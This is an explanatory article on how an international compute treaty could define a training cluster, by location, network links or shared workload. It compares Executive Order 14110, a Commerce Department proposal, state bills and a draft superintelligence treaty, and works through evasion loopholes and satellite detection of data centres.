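# How a compute treaty could define a training cluster: by place, by network or by shared job

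## Why a treaty has to say what counts as one cluster

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits or monitors the hardware developers use to train AI models. "Compute" means computing capacity. The case for regulating hardware is that the largest models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make and an inspector can count.

A compute treaty would normally set a capacity threshold above which owners must declare their chips, accept monitoring or shut down. The threshold applies to a cluster, meaning a set of chips counted as one unit. An operator might own two data halls on one campus and a third in another province, and rent a few thousand chips abroad. Whether that operator is over the threshold depends on which of these chips are counted together.

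### No treaty yet

No compute treaty is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

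In late September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the United States and China had just held their first AI dialogue. Xi Jinping was in Washington that week on a state visit, which ended with eight agreed outcomes. The Chinese list, published in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a standing AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. No item on it concerns chips or training runs. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel. Plans for the November round went as far as sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation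 and competition* (2026).

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi, by contrast, wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The meeting's one concrete agreement concerned warfare. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a shared view that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese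 entities rent in overseas data centres. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Diplomats do not urgently need a definition of "cluster", but engineers need one sooner, because it determines what evidence inspectors must gather, and the tools for gathering that evidence take time to build. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed those tools in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and judged that the vast majority still needed years of research and development.

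### Chips, servers, fabric and scheduler

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Chips are usually measured against the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. One such operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, is called a FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chip supplies it.

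Chips sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, and short, very fast links connect the chips within each one. Data moves between chips in different servers over the fabric, which consists of switches, cables and optical links. In a common H100 design, each chip has its own 400 Gbit/s port onto the fabric.

Cloud companies sell capacity in units that follow this wiring. In Google Cloud's *Terminology*, the core unit for one family of machines is a group of 72 chips with direct high-speed links. Several of these groups make up a block, and a cluster is a collection of blocks on one high-speed fabric. This definition suits customers, who want to know how many chips can exchange data at full speed. Parties to a treaty want to know how many chips could train a dangerous model together, which may be a different number.

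The last piece is the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs and records which chips ran what, and when. The operator of a hall with 12,000 chips on one fabric may assign all of them to a single job on Monday and divide them among hundreds of small jobs on Tuesday, without moving a rack or a cable. The difference shows up in the scheduler's records, which belong to the operator.

### How chips share a training run

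A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, measure the error in the model's output, and calculate how much to raise or lower each parameter. Engineers call this list of corrections the gradient. The chips then apply the corrections and begin the next step. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

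A large model does not fit on one chip. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 200 gigabytes for the parameters alone, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, giving each one different layers or slices of a layer. These chips exchange intermediate results throughout every training step, so it is best to keep them close together, and to keep those that exchange the most data inside one server.

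Then the engineers make many copies of this arrangement, and each copy processes its own share of the batch. At the end of the step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same correction, which keeps them identical. Without the averaging, the developer would end up with many different models, each trained on only part of the data.

Distant chips depend on one another because their gradients have to be averaged. In the example above, the gradient also comes to about 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. Sending it once through a single 400 Gbit/s port takes four seconds, and a large hall has thousands of such ports working in parallel. Sending it over a 1 Gbit/s internet line takes about 27 minutes. If the computation in a step lasts a few seconds, chips behind that line would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

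For years, the need for chips to exchange updates frequently was a good reason to keep a big training run in one building. That reason has weakened, partly because of low-communication training, in which groups of chips work separately for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart expected advances of this kind to let many data centres effectively act as one.

### A limit on the run, or a limit on the cluster

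Two different quantities are open to limitation, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. A run limit caps the total FLOP that go into training a model. A cluster limit caps the FLOP per second that one set of chips can deliver. The run limit is like a cap on the distance a car may travel, the cluster limit like a cap on its top speed. Time connects them:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

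Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For 12,000 H100s at 40% utilisation the sum goes as follows:

- 12,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 4.7 × 10^18 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP per day
- 10^25 ÷ (4.1 × 10^23) ≈ 24 days

Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about two and a half times as large as the first and twice as large as the second. The 40% is an assumption; at 50%, the same chips finish in under 20 days.

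The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of limit. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025.) The largest cluster allowed outside those facilities, 16 H100s, does about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day at 40% utilisation. It would need five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin.

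But this assumes that the sixteen chips work alone. A hundred such sets, each lawful by itself, would pass 10^24 in the same 18 days if they could work together without losing speed. Whether the treaty prevents this depends on how it defines a "concentration" of chips.

A run limit still requires someone to decide whether to add sites together, even though a run is one run wherever its chips stand. Nobody can determine total FLOP by looking at a building. One way to check a run limit, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is for a data centre to keep a register of what its chips did, let verifiers test the register, and then show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If ten sites each leave one million hours unexplained, each passes on its own, but together they have 3 million hours more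 than the forbidden run needs.

### Five holdings and three ways to add them

Suppose the threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents and every chip is an H100, so each chip counts as one unit.

| Holding | Chips | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Hall A | 8,000 | On a campus, 400 metres from Hall B and on the same fabric |
| Hall B | 8,000 | On the same campus and fabric as Hall A |
| Hall C | 8,000 | 900 km from the campus, with fifty 400 Gbit/s channels to it |
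| Hall D | 12,000 | A cloud hall on one fabric, with 40 tenants; the largest job uses 600 chips |
| Network E | 11,200 | 700 volunteer sites of 16 chips each, openly training one model over 1 Gbit/s internet lines |

A tenant is a customer who rents chips that someone else owns and operates.

A threshold of 10,000 chips doesn't separate what the treaty permits from what it restricts unless the treaty also says how to count them. Hall A has 8,000 chips and is under the threshold, but counting it together with Hall B gives 16,000, and adding Hall C gives 24,000. Hall D could count as 12,000 or 600. Network E could count as 11,200 or as 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

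There are three obvious rules:

- Under the co-location test, chips form one cluster if they stand in the same defined place.
- Under the fabric test, chips form one cluster if network links above a stated speed join them.
- Under the job test, chips form one cluster if they work together on one workload.

All three definitions need further details, such as the boundary of the place, the speed of the link, or the period over which a workload counts as one. Inspectors also need different evidence for each: buildings and land for the co-location test, switches and cables for the fabric test, and mostly records of what the chips did for the job test.

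Whether a network link in the table counts as "fast" depends on whether one measures the whole cable or each chip's share of it. Fifty channels of 400 Gbit/s give Hall C 20,000 Gbit/s in all, but divided among 8,000 chips that is only 2.5 Gbit/s per chip, compared with the 400 Gbit/s that a chip commonly has inside a hall. A chip in Network E has a sixteenth of a gigabit per second, one-fortieth of the share in Hall C.

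### Two ways to get it wrong

A definition can fail by missing a dangerous cluster. If each hall counts separately, Halls A, B and C each fall under 10,000 chips, but working together at 40% utilisation they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. The harm would go beyond that training run, because a treaty between rivals depends on each side being assured that the other has no secret project. Neither side can be assured of that if the other can lawfully assemble 24,000 chips out of sight.

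A definition can also fail in the opposite way, by catching a harmless cluster. Hall D is over the threshold if all its chips count together, yet its largest job, on 600 chips, would need about 16 months to reach 10^25. Inspectors would spend their time checking 40 tenants with nothing to find, and the tenants would have to expose commercially sensitive work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and costs to industry among the drawbacks of their own proposal. But Hall D is harmless because of how its owner uses it now, and the owner could remove the tenants and give the whole hall to one job.

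How much each error matters depends on what follows from crossing the threshold. If the only duty is to fill in a form, covering Hall D does little harm, and the drafters can use a broad definition. If the consequence is a ban, the same definition would close an ordinary cloud business. Large runs are still possible below the threshold, since Hall A by itself could reach 10^25 in about 37 days. A cluster limit makes such a run take longer, which leaves more time in which someone may notice it.

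Changing the threshold is no substitute for a good counting rule, because people adapt to rules. Scher and Thiergart argue that without restrictions, large runs are likely to take place in a few large data centres, where almost any definition would cover them. Under a ban, a state that meant to cheat would probably do so covertly and spread the run over many sites. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. Three such sites, each at half the invented threshold, would together reach 10^25 in under 20 days if the distance between them did not reduce utilisation. Scher and Thiergart conclude that it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small data centres. Lowering the threshold to just under 5,000 chips would cover those three sites, but it would also cover every legitimate cloud data centre of that size, and the cheating state could switch to thirty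 sites of 500 chips.

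## Definitions already written into rules and treaty drafts

The US government had to define a cluster in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order required large clusters to be reported but did not limit them. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then, officials and legislators had reused much of its wording in a federal proposal and two state bills, each of which dropped one of the order's conditions.

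### Executive Order 14110

Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" report it, along with its location and total computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defence. The Secretary was supposed to write the technical definition and keep it up to date. Until that happened a default applied, under which a cluster had to meet all of these conditions:

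- Its machines stand in a single datacenter.
- Data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connects them "transitively".
- Its theoretical maximum is 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that a chain of links is enough. If one machine has a fast link to a second, and the second has one to a third, all three belong to the cluster, even if no cable runs from the first to the third. The word matters because engineers connect the machines in a large hall through layers of switches rather than wiring every machine to every other.

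The order combined a co-location test with a fabric test and had no job test. It defined 33 terms, including "omics" and "watermarking", but not "datacenter". It also left open whether the 100 Gbit/s figure referred to one port, one machine or all traffic between two groups of machines.

The capacity figure fits the order's other main threshold of 10^26 training operations, above which developers had to report a model. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, reaches that total in 29 days. Roughly speaking, the government wanted reports on any single site that could train a reportable model in a month.

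Planned rules for American cloud companies also used the cluster definition. The companies were to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. By default, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met all the conditions above. Harned noted in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that distributed training might produce a frontier model without triggering the cluster rules. For example, a customer could divide a run of 2 × 10^26 operations between two datacenters, each a little below the capacity threshold, and the cloud rule would not apply. The developers' own duty to report did not have this gap because it depended only on the total number of operations.

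### How many chips make 10^20

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on what counts as an operation. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which can count as one operation or two. Chip makers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", which means the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. This doubles the figure on the data sheet, but only models whose zeros fall in the right pattern run faster.

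| How operations are counted | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as one | 495 trillion | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as two | 989 trillion | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, multiply-and-add as two | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, as two, with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 |

The highest chip count is eight times the lowest. A company with 60,000 H100s would be well under the threshold at 16-bit precision, with 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and over it at 8-bit precision, with 1.2 × 10^20. The order did not name a precision. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, with no minimum number of bits, and it used the theoretical maximum to measure capacity. A literal reading would use the fastest format a chip offers, but a company just under the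 threshold at 16 bits would have had a strong incentive to read the order differently. Newer chips make the problem worse, because many of them can also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

### The Commerce proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, first collected information under the order through a mandatory survey in January 2024. It then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule's stated purpose was to find out how many American companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the defence industry could rely on those models.

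The proposed definition covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. It drops the order's condition that the machines be in a single datacenter and triples the order's link speed threshold. Commerce gave no reason for either change. The higher threshold would have made little difference to a hall of H100s with one 400 Gbit/s port per chip, but it would have excluded a hall with 200 Gbit/s links, which the order covered.

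Dropping the single-datacenter requirement looks like the bigger change, since two sites with a fast enough line between them could now count as one cluster. But how far the change goes is uncertain, because Commerce described the condition as "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s in its introduction to the proposal but wrote "data center networking" in the rule itself. A fibre line between two cities is certainly networking, but lawyers could dispute whether it is data center networking.

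The proposal was clearer than the order about how to count operations. It excluded sparsity and counted a multiply-and-add as two operations. But Commerce did not state the precision either, so the threshold could still mean 101,000 H100s or half as many (the two middle rows of the table).

Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any such cluster they acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The question topics listed in the rule were about models: how the company trains them, who holds the parameters, and how they performed in safety tests. The bureau could have asked about other things, but the rule did not require companies to report the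 speed of their links, although the definition of a cluster depended on it.

Commerce never made the rule final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, had expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. Trump then revoked the order that told Commerce to write the rule, but this left in place the Defense Production Act, which had supplied the legal power. The rule does not appear among the pending, completed and withdrawn rules in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the department's latest agenda. This is weak evidence, since the summary covers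 only rules that affect international trade. The proposal has probably lapsed, but it is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew it.

### Two state bills

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also defined a cluster. According to Harned, its definition used the same link speed and capacity as Biden's order but did not require the machines to be in a single data center.

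Senator Barry Finegold filed a similar bill in Massachusetts on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) treats machines as one computing cluster if a chain of data center links joins them at more than 100 Gbit/s, the same speed as in Biden's order. The cluster must be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second and usable for training AI. The bill sets no condition on location and doesn't specify the numerical precision of the operations. In October 2025 a committee replaced it with a new version, which the Massachusetts Legislature lists as referred to the Senate's budget committee.

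The federal proposal and both state bills kept the requirement that the chips be networked together but left out the requirement that they be in the same place. None of them added a requirement about what the chips are doing.

### The "covered chip cluster"

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has a definition of a different kind. Its unit is the "covered chip cluster", which means "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of these is true:

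- They are physically co-located.
- The total bandwidth between separate servers is greater than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

These are the co-location test, the fabric test and the job test, and passing one of them is enough. (The authors amended the clause in April 2026 to deal with memory.)

The drafting is loose in places. Taken literally, "any set of AI chips" would cover seventeen H100s in seventeen different countries, making the rest of the definition superfluous. That can't be the intended reading, because another article allows smaller stockpiles to stay unmonitored as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. The bandwidth figure has a similar problem. It is summed over the links between servers, so it grows with the number of servers. For example, 26 homes with 1 Gbit/s lines have 26 Gbit/s between them.

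The examples in the clause clarify the definition a little. The covered clusters include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which is a single system of 72 chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and "every supercomputer". The most informative example is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". It doesn't mention a cable between them, so two racks on different floors would count together even if they had never exchanged data. Two of these eight-chip servers would not be covered, because the clause requires more than 16 chips.

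Scher and colleagues avoid most of the trouble over precision. They define an H100-equivalent both as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and through a measure called Total Processing Performance:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-adds per second × bits per number

For an H100 at 16 bits, the formula gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same: 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840. The formula excludes sparsity and counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, as Commerce did. If a chip's speed does not exactly double when the numbers are half as long, the result would depend on the number format, so the treaty would have to name one.

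### Why 16 chips, and why 25 Gbit/s

The limit of 16 is meant to fit the draft's limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed compared with 16-bit, and 50% utilisation, which increases it by another quarter compared with 40%. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the times would be 18 days and five years.

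They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own that many chips. The difficulty of finding small clusters also favours a higher limit. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably still fairly easy. It is unclear how hard finding them would be at 1,000 chips, and below 100 it may become quite difficult. They expect the limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and chose it partly because even lower limits would be less feasible.

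Even so, the drafters say the limit might have to fall to eight chips. The same clause appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, where a footnote describes the limit as twice the one the book called clearly safe. The limit also depends on the agreement's ban on research into better training methods. The drafters cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second.

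They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. They also wanted a figure low enough to make it hard to spread training over several sets of chips, each below the limit of 16. The first reason makes sense only if the figure applies to a single connection, because the combined speed of 26 ordinary home lines would exceed it.

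### What each party must register

Crossing the threshold has much heavier consequences than it does under the American texts. Each party must bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days and submit a register of them. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their "associated interconnects". The party must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

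The draft also forbids parties to split up, conceal or reassign chips so that they no longer meet the definition, or to rotate small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring. The treaty's technical body could change the size threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

The draft's register includes interconnects, which inspectors can compare with the 25 Gbit/s condition. Biden's order and the Commerce proposal also set link speeds, but neither gave inspectors anything to compare with them. The register does not list jobs, so inspectors can check it against a building and its cables but cannot use it to tell whether chips at two addresses are training the same model. The agreement relies on separate monitoring of how the chips are used to determine that.

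### Rules that count something else

Some newer rules restrict computing capacity without defining a cluster in this way. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule on exports of AI chips that set licensing tiers by planned computing capacity. The lowest tier covered shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. The department withdrew the draft in March, as Reuters reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The department still has a final rule on chip exports on its agenda. For an export official, counting the chips in an order is simpler than working out how the buyer will connect them, though a buyer can place several orders. Existing export rules do define a "supercomputer", partly by the volume of space it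 occupies.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that applies to the training run rather than the cluster.

### How "and" differs from "or"

Biden's order and the draft agreement both refer to place and link speed. The order required both conditions, while the draft agreement requires only one of the two, or joint work instead. A definition becomes narrower with each condition added by "and" and wider with each added by "or".

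The large gap between their size thresholds hides this difference. The order's threshold is about 6,300 times as high as the draft's at 16-bit precision, and all the chips in Halls A, B and C together reach only a quarter of the order's threshold. Applying the conditions to the five holdings with the same threshold of 10,000 chips shows what the conditions do by themselves.

| Holding | Order: one datacenter and over 100 Gbit/s | Commerce proposal: over 300 Gbit/s | Draft agreement: place, links or joint work |
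|---|---|---|---|
| Halls A and B | 16,000 if the campus is one datacenter, otherwise 8,000 each | 16,000 | 24,000, with Hall C |
| Hall C | 8,000 | 24,000 with A and B if the line between them is "data center networking", otherwise 8,000 | 24,000, with A and B |
| Hall D | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Network E | 16 per site | 16 per site | 11,200 |

All three definitions cover Hall D, the cloud hall with 40 tenants. None of them depends on who uses the chips or requires the chips to have a single owner. If two companies each owned half the machines on one fabric, the order would have counted the machines as one cluster without making clear which company had to report it.

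The choice of word also determines who has to prove what. Under the order, a company could escape the duty by failing a single condition, for instance by putting half its machines in a second datacenter. A regulator had to prove all three conditions, which covered place, links and capacity. Under the draft agreement, an operator escapes the linking test only if its chips are in separate places, have slow links and do no joint work. An inspector who finds more than 16 H100s in one building doesn't need to check the cables or the scheduler's records. For Network E, whose sites are small, far apart and on slow lines, the inspector would normally have to show that the chips were working on the same model.

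## Chips in one place

Under the co-location test, an inspector adds up the capacity of all the chips inside a boundary and compares the total with the size threshold, regardless of who owns the chips, how the cables run or what the chips are computing. The result depends almost entirely on how the treaty defines the place. Biden's order counted the machines in "a single datacenter" but didn't define a datacenter.

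### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary could be a room, a building, a fenced campus or a circle on a map. With the threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents, the choice has these effects on the five holdings:

| Boundary | Clusters over 10,000 | How an owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Hall D (12,000) | Build a wall through the hall |
| Building | Hall D | Put up two smaller buildings |
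| Fenced campus | Halls A and B together (16,000), Hall D | Split the land into two properties |
| Circle with a 500-metre radius | Halls A and B together, Hall D | Build the second hall more than a kilometre away |

Hall C, with 8,000 chips, and Network E, with only 16 chips at each site, stay under the threshold in every row. A circle containing both Hall C and the campus 900 km away would need a radius of 450 km. It would be larger than metropolitan France, and every other chip inside it would count too.

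A wider boundary costs more to evade. A partition wall is cheap, and a company that is already building can put up two buildings of 6,000 chips instead of one of 12,000 at modest extra cost. Moving the second building several kilometres away requires another plot of land, another grid connection and a long fibre link. But a wider boundary also includes more neighbouring facilities.

A campus boundary depends on fences and land titles, and the owner can change both. If a public road runs between Halls A and B, or the owner sells the land under Hall B to a subsidiary, lawyers could argue that the halls are on separate campuses. The treaty could prevent some of these arguments by ignoring ownership and treating adjoining plots as one campus.

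Defining a cluster by a circle avoids arguments about property, since an inspector needs only the buildings' coordinates. The drafters would still have to choose between two versions. In the first, chips count together if a single circle with a 500-metre radius can contain them all. In the second, each building is grouped with any building less than 500 metres away, then with that building's neighbours, and so on, much as Biden's order chained machines together through their network links. In a district with dozens of data centres, the chain could stretch across half a town. Suppose twelve halls of 1,000 chips each stand in a row, 400 metres apart. The chain makes them one cluster of 12,000 chips that is 4.4 km long, while a single circle can hold at most three halls.

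### Boundaries already in use

US export rules define a place by its volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced controls on certain goods destined for a "supercomputer" in China. Its current definition covers a computing system with at least 100 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A note to the definition relates this volume to racks of 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet on 6,400 square feet of floor, which works out at 400 racks with no gaps between them. The volume may include empty space between racks, and adjacent floors if the system has more than one storey.

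An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second in its fastest 64-bit mode, so about 1,500 of them make a supercomputer. With four eight-chip servers per rack, they fill 47 racks, about an eighth of the volume. Halls A to D would all normally qualify. The measure suits scientific computing better than AI, which mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and some recent AI chips have very little 64-bit capacity.

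Because the volume is fixed, whether a hall qualifies depends on how densely its chips are packed. If the owner of Hall A spread its 8,000 chips evenly over about 34,000 square feet, less than half a football pitch, no block of 41,600 cubic feet at rack height would hold enough of them to qualify. It is unclear whether this would work, because the regulation doesn't specify the shape of the space. The note says the space "may include" empty floor, so an official could perhaps draw an outline that skips the aisles.

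The definition isn't purely a test of co-location either, because it applies to a "system", which the regulations define as parts that operate together to perform a function. Another note to the definition refers to "closely coupled" computing cores, and one company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security what that meant. The bureau answered in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores working in parallel in the same location over a high-speed network. Computers connected through the internet over long distances do not qualify. The definition therefore excludes Network E. It probably also excludes any combination of Hall C with the campus, which would not fit into the volume anyway.

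The same agency applies its chip factory restrictions to individual buildings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) give the example of a campus where one building makes advanced chips and another makes older ones. Each building is a separate facility, so only the first is restricted. If both production lines are in one building, the whole building is restricted. Officials still expected suppliers to a mixed campus to make sure that their goods were only for the unrestricted building, since equipment can be moved between buildings. The same problem would arise with servers, which are easier to move than most factory equipment.

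Nuclear inspections also need a definition of a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives its inspectors more information and access. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), which covers thirteen European states, defines a site as the area that the state marks out in the design information for a nuclear facility. The state must include installations located alongside the facility that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment and storage. It also describes each building on the site, including its use, and supplies a map.

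A compute treaty could borrow the rule about essential services. Data halls need an electrical substation, a cooling plant and usually backup generators. If Halls A and B shared a substation, they would count as one site even with a public road between them. An owner who wanted two sites would have to build a second substation, which is expensive and visible from the air.

Letting the state draw the boundary is riskier for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA's boundary determines what a state must describe and where inspectors may go, but the agency accounts for the material separately. Under a co-location test, the boundary would determine whether a cluster exceeds the threshold, so a state would gain much more from drawing it tightly.

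The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a dataset of large clusters, in which it counts chips together if they stand on "a continuous campus without significant physical separation". It does not require high-speed links between them, since owners only sometimes connect the chips on a campus into one AI supercomputer. For recent years the dataset includes clusters with a capacity of at least 1,000 H100s. Halls A and B would probably appear in it as one cluster of 16,000, but Epoch does not specify the distance at which a separation becomes significant. Researchers can settle such cases by judgement, because a mistake only puts one wrong entry in the dataset, but a government that had to close a data centre under the rule would want a distance in metres.

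### Why count by place

A large data centre is hard to hide and even harder to move. Inspectors can visit it and count the chips without reading anyone's code, learning customers' names or relying on the scheduler's records. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. The inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stayed on site.

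Counting by place also makes enforcement simpler. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, points out that the operator of a facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. If monitoring leaves doubts, a complete shutdown is still a reliable last resort. A cluster spread over 700 addresses can't be shut down from a single point.

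A site's capacity for chips also changes slowly, because new buildings, grid connections and cooling plants take months or years. But the chips can arrive within weeks, so a site with 4,000 chips and enough power for 12,000 is worth more of an inspector's attention than one that is already full. A treaty could require owners to declare electrical capacity as well as chips.

### Shared buildings and divided projects

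The test can count unrelated chips together. Many companies rent floor space in a shared building and install their own servers. If fifteen of them keep 700 chips each in one building, its 10,500 chips exceed the threshold, although no company could train on more than 700 without help from the others. (A cloud hall with many tenants, like Hall D, raises a similar problem under a single owner.) The treaty would have to say who declares such a building. The landlord is the obvious choice because it supplies the power, but it may not know what its customers keep in their locked cages. The fifteenth company to move in would also push the other fourteen over the threshold.

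The test can also count chips separately when they work together. If the boundary is a building, Halls A and B count as 8,000 chips each even while they train one model, and no practical boundary includes all three halls. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, partly for this reason and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. With a register of individual chips, a treaty body could see that one owner had 8,000 chips at each of three addresses, but a pure co-location test would still count them as three clusters below the threshold.

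The location of a chip also does not reveal who is using it. While the Bureau of Industry and Security was revising its export rules, a commenter warned that Chinese users could run their work on rented computers in other countries. The bureau said it shared the concern and was considering how to respond.

A limit by place also gives owners a reason to spread their chips over smaller sites, which inspectors are less likely to find.

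### Finding a site from outside

An inspector can begin with satellite images, which require no permission from the country under inspection. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes of facility.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
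|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The largest of the three facilities fits into about 2,000 square metres and stands out because it produces a lot of heat for its size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The smallest facility fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive outward sign.

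Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. The 10 MW figure rests on a single image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). With only four sites, missing all of them is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate of up to about 50% for such sites. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

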